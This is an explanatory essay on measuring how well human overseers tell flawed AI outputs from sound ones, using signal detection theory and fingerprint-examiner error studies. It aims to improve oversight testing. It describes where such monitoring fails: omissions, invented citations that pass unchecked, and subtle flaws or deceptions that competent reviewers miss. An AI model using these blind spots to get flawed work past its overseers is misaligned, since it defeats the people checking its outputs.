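# Testing and training human overseers to catch subtle flaws in AI outputs

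## What discrimination ability is and how it differs from bias

Human oversight of artificial intelligence means having people, called overseers, check what an AI system produces and step in when something is wrong. For example, a doctor might read through a treatment plan drafted by software, a programmer might approve or reject code, and a teacher might look over automated grades. In the European Union this is partly a legal duty. *Human oversight of AI*, an article in the psychology magazine In-Mind, explains that Article 14 of the AI Act requires effective human oversight of high-risk systems, which include some uses in hiring, law enforcement and health care. Oversight works only if overseers can tell flawed outputs from sound ones. This is difficult when the flaws are subtle, meaning errors or deceptions that a competent person can miss on ordinary inspection. Psychologists have long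 studied the same kind of ability in other settings, from hearing faint tones to reading medical scans, and their way of measuring it also applies to AI oversight.

*EduPanel* (Dong, Lin and Lee, 2026) reports a small test of human oversight. An AI system scored 12 teaching videos on ten aspects of teaching, such as factual accuracy and pacing, from 1 to 5 with a written rationale. Twelve people with teaching experience then rated how far they agreed with each score, also from 1 to 5. The researchers had altered some of the scores beforehand. The analysis covers 26 of these planted errors (flaws put into an output on purpose to see whether the overseer catches them), each at least two points away from the system's original score. The reviewers knew that the system could be wrong, but not that anyone had altered its scores. If a rating of 1 or 2 counts as a flag, they flagged 44% of the planted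 errors and 10% of the 80 sound scores.

The 44% cannot show by itself whether these people were any good, since a reviewer who disagreed with everything would have caught all 26. The 10% has to come in too. Every judgment of this kind ends in one of four ways, and the study's percentages translate into roughly these counts:

| | Flagged | Passed |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed output (312 judgments) | Hit: about 137 | Miss: about 175 |
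| Sound output (960 judgments) | False alarm: about 96 | Correct pass: about 864 |

Each row adds up to 100%, so the table holds only two independent numbers, the hit rate and the false alarm rate. Filling it in requires ground truth, a correct answer for each item that is established independently of the person being tested. The researchers had this for the errors they planted, but for the sound scores they relied on one adjudicator who had read the AI's commentary, so a few of the 96 false alarms may be fair disagreements.

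### Two distributions and a cut-off

Signal detection theory uses those two rates to measure two separate properties of the overseer. *Signal Detection Theory* (Wixted, 2026) traces the theory's central idea to Gustav Fechner, who proposed in 1860 that a sensation is a noisy measurement. If someone lifts a 20-gram weight and an 18-gram weight many times, the lighter one will sometimes feel heavier. When they then pick the wrong weight, they are reporting what they felt rather than guessing.

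In the model as applied to oversight, each output gives the overseer a stronger or weaker impression that it is flawed. Flawed outputs look worse on average, but some sound ones look suspicious by chance and some flawed ones look fine. On a plot of impression strength, flawed and sound outputs therefore form two overlapping bell curves, with the flawed curve further to the right. The overseer sets a cut-off and flags every output beyond it. The hit rate is the share of the flawed curve beyond the cut-off, and the false alarm rate is the share of the sound curve beyond it.

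Discrimination, written d′ ("d prime"), is the distance between the peaks of the two curves in standard deviations. The criterion, c, is the position of the cut-off relative to the midpoint between the peaks. In the simplest version, where both curves have the same spread, the two rates are enough to calculate both:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

c = −½[z(hit rate) + z(false alarm rate)]

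The function z converts a proportion into standard deviations on a normal curve, so z(0.50) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.16) is about −1. A d′ of 0 means the overseer cannot tell flawed outputs from sound ones. A positive c means the overseer requires a lot of evidence before flagging an output, and a lower c means more flags, both correct and false.

As a group, the video reviewers had a d′ of about 1.13 and a c of about 0.72. They could see a difference between planted errors and sound scores, but they were reluctant to flag scores. With the same d′ and a cut-off at the midpoint (c = 0), they would have flagged about 71% of the planted errors and 29% of the sound scores.

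The formulas break down when a rate is exactly 0 or 1, because z is then infinite. Wixted's remedy is to replace a perfect hit rate with 1 − 0.5/N, where N is the number of flawed items, and a false alarm rate of zero with 0.5/N, where N is the number of sound ones. With this correction, a very high d′ from a short test partly reflects the test's length. Someone with 48% hits and no false alarms gets a d′ of about 2.0 if the test has 25 sound items, and about 2.5 if it has 100.

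A single pair of hit and false-alarm rates describes an overseer at only one cut-off. If the same person becomes stricter or more lenient, the pair moves along the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, which plots hits against false alarms for every possible cut-off. Confidence ratings can trace this curve with less testing, since each step on the rating scale serves as a cut-off. Better discrimination bows the curve towards the corner with all hits and no false alarms. The area under the curve (AUC) summarises this as one number, from 0.5 for chance to 1 for perfect separation. AUC does not require the bell curves to have equal spread, and for that reason Wixted considers it often the more robust measure in applied work.

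AUC can also be understood through a forced choice, in which an overseer sees one flawed and one sound output side by side and picks the one that looks worse. This needs no cut-off because the overseer only compares the two outputs. The share of correct picks should equal the AUC. Dong and colleagues report an AUC of 0.77 from their agreement ratings, which means that a randomly chosen planted error draws lower agreement than a randomly chosen sound score 77% of the time. The equal-spread model predicts 0.79 from the 44% and the 10% alone, so it fits these data fairly well.

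### A course that moves only the cut-off

Suppose an overseer takes a test in which half the outputs are flawed, completes a training course, and then takes a second test of equal difficulty.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Hit rate | 70% | 85% |
| False alarm rate | 20% | 38% |
| d′ | 0.524 + 0.842 ≈ 1.37 | 1.036 + 0.305 ≈ 1.34 |
| c | 0.16 | −0.37 |
| Expected score in a forced choice | 83% | 83% |

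The course halved the share of flaws the overseer misses, but it did not raise d′, which is if anything slightly lower. An organiser who looked only at hits would mistake this for success. The overseer has become more willing to flag outputs, not better at telling flawed ones from sound ones. An instruction to flag more readily would have had the same effect, because moving the cut-off along the overseer's original curve until hits reach 85% raises false alarms to 37%. If the course had improved discrimination, hits could have risen to 85% with false alarms still at 20%, for a d′ of about 1.88.

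A lower cut-off for flagging outputs may still be useful. When a missed flaw could kill someone and a false alarm wastes a minute, the employer should want overseers to be more suspicious, though the best cut-off is higher when flaws are rare. But the employer should not assume that training that lowered the cut-off also improved discrimination.

What to fix when an overseer does badly also depends on whether the problem is discrimination or bias. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), which uses language models rather than people as overseers, sets out two rival predictions about what happens when an AI shows long, rigorous-looking reasoning. The reasoning might make errors harder to see, which would lower d′, or it might make the overseer doubt everything, which would lower c. Either could reduce accuracy, but the remedies would be opposite.

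### The same overseer at a one per cent base rate

Tests often contain a high proportion of flawed items, because they would otherwise take too long. In actual work, the base rate, which is the share of outputs under review that are flawed, can be much lower. If it is 1%, an overseer who receives 10,000 outputs will have 100 flawed ones and 9,900 sound ones.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws caught | 70 | 85 |
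| Flaws missed | 30 | 15 |
| False alarms | 1,980 | 3,762 |
| Share of flags that are correct | 3.4% | 2.2% |

After the course, the overseer catches 15 more flaws but raises 1,782 more false alarms, or about 119 for each extra flaw caught. If each flag takes ten minutes to check, the extra flags take about 300 hours. On the test, where half the items were flawed, 78% of the untrained overseer's flags were correct. At work 3.4% are, although the overseer's discrimination ability and cut-off are the same. Hit and false alarm rates can carry over from a test to a job if the items and the overseer's habits stay the same, but the share of correct flags can't, because it depends on the base rate.

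The same arithmetic applies to an example in In-Mind, which asks how often doctors who are right in 80% of cases could tell the right answers from the wrong ones of DocBot, an imaginary diagnostic tool that is right in 90%. Suppose the diagnosis is yes-or-no, doctor and machine err independently, and the doctor overrules DocBot whenever they disagree. In 1,000 cases, the doctor corrects 80 of DocBot's 100 errors but also spoils 180 of its 900 correct answers. That is a hit rate of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 20%, which gives a respectable d′ of 1.68. Yet accuracy drops from 90% to 80%, the same as the doctor would achieve alone. Overruling DocBot less often would help, and so would treating a disagreement as a reason to look again instead of a verdict. The assumption of independence is generous, because a case that fools the machine may well fool the doctor too.

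### Percent correct, agreement, confidence and calibration

Percent correct is the most familiar score, but it is easy to misread. In the stream of 10,000, an overseer who passes everything unread is right 99% of the time with a d′ of zero, while the untrained overseer in the example scores about 80%. Testing with equal numbers of flawed and sound outputs only partly solves the problem. Wixted compares two people on a memory test with equal numbers of old and new faces. One has 84% hits and 16% false alarms, and the other has 98% hits and 50% false alarms. Both have a d′ of 2.0, meaning they remember the faces equally well, but the first scores 84% correct and the second 74% because the second is more willing to call a face old.

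Percent correct can also stay the same when the cut-off changes. In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, Benk and Miller (2026) had 290 people judge whether a given theme was present among 16 words, some of them decoys. Some people worked alone, some received recommendations from an AI that was right 70% of the time, and some could explore evidence with the AI's help but got no recommendation. Neither overall accuracy nor d′ differed significantly between the groups. But people who saw recommendations accepted a theme on less evidence, and their c was 0.19 to 0.34 lower than that of people without AI. The "signal" here was a theme rather than a flaw, so a lower c meant more themes accepted. With only ten trials in each phase, the estimate for any one person is rough, but the shift appeared in all three versions of the interface that included a recommendation.

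When nobody knows the right answer, agreement between raters can't establish that they are right, because they can share a mistake. One of the videos in the EduPanel study placed the copying of DNA in the first phase of meiosis, though it happens before the cell starts to divide. All 12 reviewers, working without the AI at that stage, accepted the explanation as essentially correct, though one said they lacked the knowledge to judge; the AI flagged the error. Agreement can also rise because everybody has read the same advice. After the reviewers saw the AI's scores, their agreement rose from 0.38 to 0.50 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Their average error also fell, by 0.14 points against a reference that drew on the AI's commentary but by only 0.05 to 0.10 against references that did not.

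Confidence can change while ability stays the same. *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, 2026) asked 48 physicians and final-year medical students to classify heart sounds as normal or abnormal with the help of an AI whose accuracy fell from 90% in the first block of trials to 0% in the fourth. Half of the participants gave a verdict and a confidence rating before they saw the AI's answer. The accuracy of these unaided verdicts did not decline significantly over the four blocks, but participants' confidence in them fell. Using confidence to measure skill would therefore have led to the wrong conclusion that the participants were getting worse.

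Most instruments collect general self-assessments, which are a step further from performance. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (Peh, Dodgson and colleagues, 2026) cites a review that found 16 scales of AI literacy, only 3 of which had people perform a task. The paper also distinguishes knowing that language models make things up from catching an invention in one's own work under time pressure.

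Calibration is the match between stated confidence and actual success. When a well-calibrated person gives verdicts at 80% confidence, 80% of them are correct. Calibration is useful, and overconfidence is a known hazard in code review, but a person can be well calibrated without being able to tell flawed outputs from sound ones. If 1% of the 10,000 outputs are flawed, an overseer who gives each one a 1% chance of being flawed is perfectly calibrated and finds nothing. Whether someone is more confident in right answers than in wrong ones is a separate question. Maniscalco and Lau developed a measure of this, called meta-d′, in *Signal Detection Theory Analysis of Type 1 and Type 2 Data*. It separates how well confidence tracks accuracy from how sure the person generally feels. An overseer with a high meta-d′ knows which verdicts to send for a second opinion, even if many of the verdicts are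 wrong.

### The model applied to AI oversight

Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, argue for treating oversight as signal detection. They take the effective oversight called for in laws and guidelines to mean oversight that reliably reduces the risks of using the system, and they argue that detecting errors reliably is crucial for this. They divide detection into the two parts described above, sensitivity (how well people can detect errors) and response bias (how inclined they are to report one, given the evidence they perceive).

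Langer and colleagues apply their model to unfair outputs as well as inaccurate ones, but unfairness requires an extra step. An inaccurate diagnosis is wrong whatever the overseer's values, whereas unfairness depends on a standard that, they insist, someone has to choose. If a hiring tool shortlists 30% of the men who apply and 20% of the women, that gap is a flaw under a rule of equal selection rates, and an overseer who flags it scores a hit. Under a rule that equally qualified applicants must get equal scores, the gap may not be a flaw, in which case the same flag is a false alarm. The overseer's d′ can therefore change because the employer adopts another rule, even if the overseer judges exactly as before. A low score for detecting unfairness may mean that the overseer is poor at telling fair outputs from unfair ones, or that the overseer and the tester are applying different standards.

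Langer and colleagues group the influences on sensitivity (d′) and response bias (c) into features of the task, the system and the person. Benk and Miller, who build on this account, offer some evidence that different factors can affect sensitivity and bias separately. In their study, knowledge of the task was associated with higher d′ but had no effect on c, while interface design changed c but not d′. If this holds more widely, hiring more knowledgeable overseers will not undo a bias that the software induces. However, the participants were members of the public solving word puzzles, so the study is still weak evidence about professionals.

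Detection is also only one part of oversight. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) lists four conditions for effective oversight: the overseer must have the power to change what happens, know enough about the situation, be in control of their own actions, and want to reduce the risk. Discrimination is part of the second condition. An overseer with a high d′ still cannot prevent harm if the stop button does not work.

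### Where the model strains

Some flaws are harder to catch than others, but the simple model uses one curve for all flawed outputs. Dong and colleagues found that reviewers caught 29% of planted errors that were off by two points, 41% of those off by three and 55% of those off by four. The false-alarm rate was 10% throughout, so d′ was roughly 0.7, 1.1 and 1.4 for the same people on the same day. A single figure for reviewers' discrimination is therefore an average that depends on the mix of flaws the researchers planted.

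The direction of an error matters as well as its size. The same reviewers caught 51% of scores that were too generous and 40% of scores that were too harsh. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, held the size of the error constant. They showed 1,339 Greek teachers a piece of schoolwork graded 5 out of 10 that deserved either 8 or 2, and told them that the grade came from a colleague or from an AI. When the grade was too harsh, teachers who believed it came from an AI ended up 22% further from the fair mark than those who believed it came from a colleague. When it was too lenient, the label made no significant difference. The teachers had a list marking every answer as correct or incorrect, so the evidence was plain in all four conditions, but they varied in how much weight they gave the AI's grade against that evidence.

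Omissions are even harder to catch. *For the record*, a review of software that drafts clinical notes from conversations, says that a missing item may be particularly difficult to identify because the clinician has to recognise what is absent instead of correcting what is there. An overseer might have a high d′ for false statements and a d′ near zero for omissions, and a test made up only of false statements would not reveal the difference.

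An output can also be partly flawed, such as a summary that is a little misleading. Parasuraman, Masalonis and Hancock (2000), in *Fuzzy signal detection theory*, adapted the formulas to such cases. An output that is 0.7 flawed and draws a response of strength 0.4 counts as 0.4 of a hit, 0.3 of a miss and 0.3 of a correct pass. The analyst adds up these fractions and calculates the rates as before. But someone must first decide what makes an output 0.7 flawed, which may be harder than deciding whether to reject it.

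The most serious difficulty with the basic model is that it assumes overseers only compare an impression with a cut-off, when they also search for evidence. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) retains the signal detection view but describes overseers who look for cues and accumulate evidence until it warrants stepping in. This works only if the relevant cue is available and the overseer notices it and interprets it correctly. A failure at any of these points lowers the measured d′, but the remedies differ. An unavailable cue calls for access to the right records, a missed cue for a clearer screen or training in where to look, and a misread cue for better knowledge of the subject.

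An invented citation in an AI-written report may look exactly like a real one to someone who reads only the text, in which case d′ is close to zero. The flaw is obvious to someone who opens the source. Suppose an overseer opens the sources for 60% of reports, catches every invented citation in those, and passes the rest without checking. The result is 60% hits and no false alarms. The formulas will produce a d′ from these rates after the correction for a zero rate, but the rates don't come from overlapping curves, so moving a cut-off would change nothing and the overseer would have to open more sources to catch more.

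## Error rates measured in studies of fingerprint examiners

Fingerprint examiners have the relevant evidence in front of them, unlike someone reading a report with invented citations. They compare a latent print, which a person left by accident at a crime scene, with an exemplar, a usually clearer print that the police took from a known person with ink or a scanner. Their task is to judge whether the same finger made both. This can be hard because latents are often small, smudged or distorted, and there is no agreed number of matching features that establishes a match. Examiners first decide whether the latent is clear enough to use. If it is, they compare the prints and choose identification (same finger), exclusion (different fingers) or inconclusive.

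The exemplar often comes from a computer search, which returns a list of the prints in a database most like the latent. The examiner accepts or rejects each candidate, which makes the work a fair stand-in for AI oversight. In a false identification, the examiner accepts a candidate that should have been rejected. Fingerprint researchers call this a false positive, but it corresponds to a miss in AI oversight, where the overseer passes a flawed output. In a false exclusion, the examiner rejects a correct candidate, which corresponds to a false alarm.

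Police and courts used fingerprints for about a century before anyone measured examiners' error rates on a large scale. In 1993 the US Supreme Court listed a method's known or potential error rate among the things a judge may weigh before admitting scientific testimony. In 2004 the FBI wrongly matched a print from the Madrid train bombings to Brandon Mayfield, an American with no connection to the attacks, and arrested him. According to the National Institute of Justice's *The History and Legacy of the Latent Fingerprint Black Box Study* (2022), an FBI committee then recommended black-box studies, which check examiners' conclusions against known answers without evaluating how the examiners reached them.

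### The 2011 study

The first large study came from the FBI Laboratory and Noblis, a non-profit research organisation. Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues (2011), in *Accuracy and reliability of forensic latent fingerprint decisions*, tested 169 practising examiners with a median of ten years' experience. They assembled 744 pairs of prints, 520 mated (from the same finger) and 224 non-mated. They knew the right answers because the latent prints came from 21 known people. To make the non-mated pairs hard to tell apart, they searched an FBI database of more than 58 million people for prints that resembled the latents.

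Each examiner was randomly assigned about 100 pairs, on average 69 mated and 33 non-mated, and had several weeks to work through them. Examiners saw the latent first, judged whether it was usable, and only then saw the exemplar. They could not go back to an earlier pair. The researchers asked them to be as diligent as in casework and promised them anonymity.

Five examiners made a total of six false identifications in 4,083 comparisons of non-mated pairs, a rate of 0.1%. False exclusions were far more common, occurring in 7.5% of comparisons of mated pairs, and 85% of examiners made at least one. Yet 65% of participants said they were unaware of ever having made a false exclusion since their training. An overseer's belief that they rarely reject good work may be just as unreliable if nobody tells them when they do.

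Part of the imbalance comes from where examiners set their cut-off. Ulery and colleagues explain that examiners work in a culture that treats a false identification as the more serious error, and that they usually need less information to exclude than to identify. The reviewers of AI-scored teaching videos leaned towards accepting instead. Examiners also seem to have differed in their cut-offs, since those who correctly excluded more non-mated pairs also tended to wrongly exclude more mated pairs. Length of experience did not correlate significantly with the rate of correct identifications, correct exclusions or false exclusions.

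Some errors had a visible cause. Four of the five latents behind the false identifications came from galvanised metal that technicians had treated with glue vapour and light grey powder, although such prints made up only 18% of the non-mated latents. The treatment often reversed the image, so ridges appeared light instead of dark. Distortion explained many false exclusions. In one mated pair with a badly distorted exemplar, 15 of 18 examiners said the prints came from different fingers, and none made the correct identification. Examiners' difficulty ratings were an incomplete warning of error, since they rated only two of the six comparisons that ended in false identifications as difficult.

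### Reading a rate of 0.1%

Examiners in this test made false identifications in 0.1% of non-mated comparisons. The National Institute of Justice's article misreads this figure as meaning that examiners who declared a match were wrong once in 1,000 times. The share of identifications that are wrong depends on the mix of mated and non-mated pairs, just as the share of correct flags in oversight depends on the mix of flawed and sound outputs. In this test, where 59% of the relevant comparisons were mated, about two identifications in 1,000 were wrong. About 11% of exclusions were also wrong, rather than the "nearly 8 out of 100" given in the article.

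The published percentages imply that the examiners identified about 61% of the mated pairs they compared. If only 100 of 10,000 pairs were mated, the examiners would make about 61 correct identifications and 15 false ones, so roughly one identification in five would be wrong.

Six errors are too few to estimate a rate precisely. If every comparison were independent, a 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.05% to 0.3%, and the real uncertainty is larger because errors cluster in particular examiners. The data are much too sparse to estimate a rate for a single examiner. Someone who makes no false identifications in 33 non-mated pairs could still have a true rate of almost 9%, so Ulery and colleagues did not try to measure this rate for individuals.

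The same arithmetic applies to AI studies. In *We Fixed the Scorer First, and Cluster Correction Killed Our Own Planted-Defect* (2026), a paper on AI code review, a second model re-checked 40 labels and agreed with all of them, but the true disagreement rate could still be about 7%. To show with 95% confidence that they miss fewer than one flaw in 1,000, an overseer would have to check about 3,000 flawed items without a miss. Few employers could test one person that much, so they can use short tests to identify poor overseers but not to confirm that someone's miss rate is that low.

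### Lapses and stable weaknesses

A single test can't show whether an examiner would repeat an error. In *Repeatability and Reproducibility of Decisions by Latent Fingerprint Examiners*, Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues (2012) retested 72 of the original participants after about seven months. Each examiner received 25 pairs from the first test, including pairs they had got wrong, and wasn't told that the pairs were repeats. The researchers compared repeatability, which is how often the same examiner reaches the same decision on the same prints, with reproducibility, which is how often a different examiner does.

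Examiners repeated 89% of their identifications and 90% of their exclusions. Most of the changed decisions became inconclusive, and most changes were on pairs that other examiners also disagreed about. Examiners repeated 92% of the identifications they had rated as medium or easier, but only 69% of those they had rated as difficult. Much of the inconsistency therefore came from borderline prints, where a slightly different reading of the ridges can change the decision.

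Errors were much less stable than correct answers. Of 226 false exclusions, examiners repeated 68, or 30%. In 97 cases they switched to inconclusive, in 47 to the correct identification, and in 14 they now thought the latent unusable. At first sight this suggests that most false exclusions are lapses, but 30% is still far above what chance alone would produce:

| Mated pairs shown to | Share wrongly excluded |
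|---|---|
| The retested examiners, in the first test | 6.3% |
| The same examiner again, after no false exclusion the first time | 3% |
| A different examiner, after a colleague's false exclusion | 19% |
| The same examiner again, after a false exclusion | 30% |

If false exclusions occurred at random, the last two figures would be close to 6%. The figure rises to 19% because some pairs of prints mislead many examiners, and further to 30% because examiners with high error rates make a disproportionate share of the false exclusions. If examiners had been perfectly consistent in their errors, the 30% figure would have been near 100%, so false exclusions in this study also depended partly on how an examiner happened to judge a pair that day.

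The best remedy depends on the cause of the error. Training helps most when the same person keeps making the same kind of mistake. A second look can catch a lapse, and an image that misleads almost everyone may call for better evidence or a different procedure. Testing overseers only once won't show which of these causes led to a missed flaw.

The retest provides much less evidence about false identifications. Examiners saw four of the six pairs again, one of them in a separate retest after three months, and nobody repeated the error. Two of the new decisions were exclusions and two were inconclusive. But even if false identifications were as repeatable as false exclusions, four retests would produce no repeats about a quarter of the time. The result is consistent with these errors being lapses but does not establish that they are.

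### What a second examiner would catch

Reproducibility gives firmer evidence about false identifications. In the 2011 study, other examiners made about 140 comparisons of the six pairs that had produced these errors, and none of them made an identification. For five of the pairs, a large majority correctly reported an exclusion. An independent second examination would therefore have contradicted every false identification and prompted a review.

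Ulery and colleagues inferred this from separate answers, without running a real checking procedure. The inference holds only if the second examiner does not know the first one's conclusion, and in practice the second examiner typically does. Hiding the verdict is not enough if a laboratory sends only identifications for checking, because the second examiner can then guess it. The 2011 paper recommends mixing in other kinds of conclusion. An organisation that asks a second overseer to confirm only approved outputs would reveal the first verdict in the same way.

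Second examinations are less effective at catching false exclusions. Using the retest data, Ulery and colleagues estimate that an independent colleague would contradict 81% of them, while the other 19% would pass the check with a second expert's apparent support. When the original examiners repeated the comparisons months later, they contradicted 70% of their own false exclusions.

Multiplying two examiners' error rates overstates the benefit of a second examiner, because several examiners erred on the same misleading pairs. In the 2011 data, examiners wrongly excluded 5.3% of all the mated pairs they saw, counting those with unusable latents. If their errors were independent, two examiners would both exclude the same mated pair about 0.3% of the time. The estimate from their actual answers was 0.85%, roughly three times as high.

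### The newer study and its closer look-alikes

By the 2020s the search software had improved. The database had also grown, from about 58 million people in 2009 to 128 million in 2021, according to the FBI's *Latent Print Examiner Black Box 2022 Study* (2022), a draft of the instructions for participants. A better search of a larger database finds the right finger more often, but when that finger is not in the database, it returns wrong candidates that look more like the latent. The FBI wanted to know whether this had made examiners less accurate. Overseers may face a similar problem if better AI systems produce flaws that look more like sound work.

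Hicklin, Richetelli and colleagues (2025), in *Accuracy and Reproducibility of Latent Print Decisions on Comparisons from Searches*, report the results. They assigned each of 156 examiners 100 pairs, 80 non-mated and 20 mated, out of a pool of 300. As To and Cuellar (2026), in *Forensic Fingerprint Examiner Performance, from Hicklin et al. 2025*, note, the participants did not know these proportions, and some did not finish. The study collected 14,224 responses:

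| Response | Mated pairs (2,830 responses) | Non-mated pairs (11,394 responses) |
|---|---|---|
| Identification | 62.6% | 0.2% |
| Exclusion | 4.2% | 69.8% |
| Inconclusive | 17.5% | 12.9% |
| No value (print unusable) | 15.8% | 17.2% |

Hicklin and colleagues found no evidence that false identifications had become more frequent. They suggest that precautions some agencies have taken with database searches may be working, though a black-box study cannot show why examiners performed as they did. False exclusions fell from 5.3% of all responses to mated pairs in the 2011 study to 4.2% in the newer one. The 7.5% figure for 2011 is not comparable with the 4.2% because it leaves out responses where the examiner found a print unusable. The two studies used different examiners and prints, so the fall does not necessarily mean that the profession improved.

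Other examiners reproduced none of the false identifications and 15% of the false exclusions. Both results are close to those from the earlier tests.

### A few people behind most of the worst errors

One participant made most of the false identifications in the newer study. A rate of 0.2% in 11,394 responses means about 23 errors. If more than half came from one person who saw about 80 non-mated pairs, that person's rate was probably above 10%, while the rate for everyone else together was about 0.1% or less. The study would have reported that lower rate if this examiner had not volunteered.

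Errors were similarly concentrated in studies of other kinds of evidence. In *Accuracy, reproducibility, and repeatability of forensic footwear examiner decisions*, a single participant also made most of the false identifications. In *Accuracy of comparison decisions by forensic firearms examiners* (Monson, Smith and Peters, 2022), 173 examiners made 8,640 comparisons of bullets and cartridge cases, and a limited number of them made most of the errors. Monson and colleagues therefore used a statistical model that lets each examiner have a different error rate. For bullets, it gave a false identification rate of 0.66%, with a 95% interval from 0.31% to 1.42%, which is wide for such a large study.

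False exclusions of fingerprints are spread across more examiners than false identifications. In the 2011 study, 85% of examiners made at least one, so removing a few people could not have eliminated them, although individual rates varied considerably. An organisation that finds a similar split among its overseers might retrain or reassign the few who pass many flawed outputs, and change the general procedure to address the false alarms that almost everyone raises.

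### Copying the design for AI oversight

The most valuable feature to copy is reliable ground truth. *One note in three* (2026), an audit of AI systems that draft medical notes, shows the problem with lacking it. Omissions made up 23% of the errors in that audit, compared with 54% to 86% in earlier ones. Both the products and the reviewers' standards differed, and the earlier audits did not measure how much the standards mattered. Agreement from a second AI model is no substitute for ground truth because models can share errors, according to the code review paper.

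Fingerprint researchers have an advantage over researchers who study AI oversight, because two prints either come from the same finger or they do not. It is easier to confirm that an AI output has a flaw than to confirm that it has none. For example, a failing test can prove that a program has a bug, but a program that passes every test may still contain one. Researchers who study oversight therefore need to check the supposedly sound items especially carefully, or they will count some correct flags as false alarms.

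The realistic difficulty of the fingerprint tests is also worth copying. The FBI and Noblis took their non-mated pairs from the kind of searches that produce hard cases in real work. A study of code reviewers could use bugs that earlier reviewers missed and users later found, along with correct code that had looked suspicious. Errors invented by a researcher may be much easier or harder to catch than these. The video reviewers' d′ depended heavily on the size of the planted errors, so the choice of test items can affect results as much as the choice of reviewers.

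Participants should not know what proportion of the items are flawed. An overseer who knows that half are flawed can keep flagging items until half are flagged. The 2011 study varied the mix of mated and non-mated pairs between examiners, and the newer study fixed the mix without telling them what it was. Non-mated pairs, the counterpart of flawed outputs, made up about a third of the first test and four-fifths of the second, so neither test shows how often people miss a flaw that occurs once in 100 items.

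Several people also need to judge each item. An average of 23 examiners saw each pair in the 2011 study and about 47 in the newer one, so the researchers could tell whether errors came from a misleading pair or an error-prone examiner. If only one overseer checks each AI output, a miss could be due to either the output or the overseer. However, when more people judge each item, the same number of judgments covers fewer different items. Repeating some items months later, as the 2012 study did, reduces that number slightly further but also helps to separate lapses from lasting weaknesses.

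Copying all of this would still leave some of the weaknesses of the fingerprint studies. Quigley-McBride and Blackall (2025), in *On the Continuum of Foundational Validity*, object that the field relies on a handful of black-box studies and that much of the research on error rates comes from one group. Other work under different conditions has found false identification rates of 15.9% and 18.1%. They also point out that examiners follow no standard procedure detailed enough to show which method produced the low error rates. An employer can measure how well its current overseers perform without knowing their methods, but to train new ones it needs to know what the successful overseers did.

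The participants also knew that researchers were testing them. Quigley-McBride and Blackall note that examiners may be less willing to declare a match under those conditions, in which case false identifications could be more common in casework than in the studies. Similarly, if overseers look harder for flaws during a test than in ordinary work, the test would understate their usual miss rate.

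## How unsure answers and missing data change an error rate

An examiner who is reluctant to declare a match can answer "inconclusive". In the 2025 fingerprint study, *Accuracy and Reproducibility of Latent Print Decisions on Comparisons from Searches*, almost a third of all responses were undecided, meaning that the examiner either called the comparison inconclusive or found the latent unusable. The error rates depend heavily on what an analyst does with those responses:

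| Treatment of undecided responses | Error rate, non-mated pairs | Error rate, mated pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as correct | 0.2% | 4.2% |
| Leave them out | 0.3% | 6.3% |
| Count them as failures | 30.2% | 37.4% |

An analyst might also drop the unusable latents and keep only the completed comparisons, which lowers the failure rates in the bottom row to 15.8% and 25.7%.

All of these figures are correct, but they measure different things. The 0.2% is the chance that an examiner who receives one of these non-mated pairs will declare a match. The 0.3% is the chance of a declared match when the examiner reaches a conclusion. The 30.2% is the chance that the examiner fails to clear a person who did not leave the print, which also matters to an innocent suspect.

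### The dispute over inconclusives

Most black-box studies keep inconclusive answers in the total but never count them as errors, which lowers the error rate just as counting them as correct would. According to Khan and Carriquiry (2022), in *Shining a Light on Forensic Black-Box Studies*, one provider of forensic tests treated inconclusives as errors until about 1998, and seems to have stopped partly because firearms examiners were making so many errors. Never counting inconclusives as errors lets examiners lower their error rate by answering "inconclusive" on hard comparisons, and an examiner who gave that answer every time would have an error rate of zero despite being useless.

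Dror and Scurich (2020) went further, in one of eight papers reviewed in *Inconclusive decisions and error rates in forensic science* (Swofford, Lund and colleagues, 2024). They accept that some comparisons should end as inconclusive. But they argue that the samples themselves determine whether there is enough information for a decision, so an examiner who answers "inconclusive" when there is enough has made an error. To find out which samples have enough, they would ask a panel of independent experts or use the consensus among the study's participants.

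Weller and Morris replied that there are only two possible truths, same source and different source, and that agreement with a panel measures reproducibility rather than accuracy. A consensus can also disappear when more people are asked. Hicklin, Ulery and colleagues (2020), in *Why do latent fingerprint examiners differ in their conclusions?*, took seven pairs of prints on which 9 to 15 examiners had all agreed and showed them to at least 25 more, after which none of the seven remained unanimous. Arkes and Koehler argued that an inconclusive answer makes no claim about the source and so cannot be false. That is true, but an examiner who gives that answer too often is still a problem for an employer.

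Hofmann, Carriquiry and VanderPlas compared four ways to treat inconclusive answers, which were to ignore them or to count them as correct, incorrect or exclusions. They also distinguished how often examiners declare a match between samples from different sources from how often a declared match is wrong. The second rate is closer to what a court wants to know, but Swofford and colleagues object that it depends on the mix of items in the study.

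A later exchange about handwriting shows that counting inconclusive answers sometimes changes the error rate very little. In *On the (mis)calculation of forensic science error rates*, Kukucka (2022) objected to a reported false positive rate of 3.1%, or 114 errors in 3,713 decisions. Leaving out the inconclusives raised it to 3.6%. Hicklin, Eisenhart and colleagues (2022) defended their study in *Reply to Kukucka*, answering that they had not treated inconclusives as correct, because inconclusives did not count towards the rate of correct answers either. Readers need both rates to work out how inconclusives were counted.

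Swofford and colleagues, who work at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, propose to stop labelling inconclusives as correct or incorrect. Researchers would instead publish how often each of the three answers occurred on mated and on non-mated pairs. Whether an examiner should have answered "inconclusive" would be judged separately, by whether they followed their laboratory's procedure. This is the most sensible position in the dispute, but that judgment is possible only where a procedure specifies how much evidence is enough, and fingerprint examiners generally have no such procedure.

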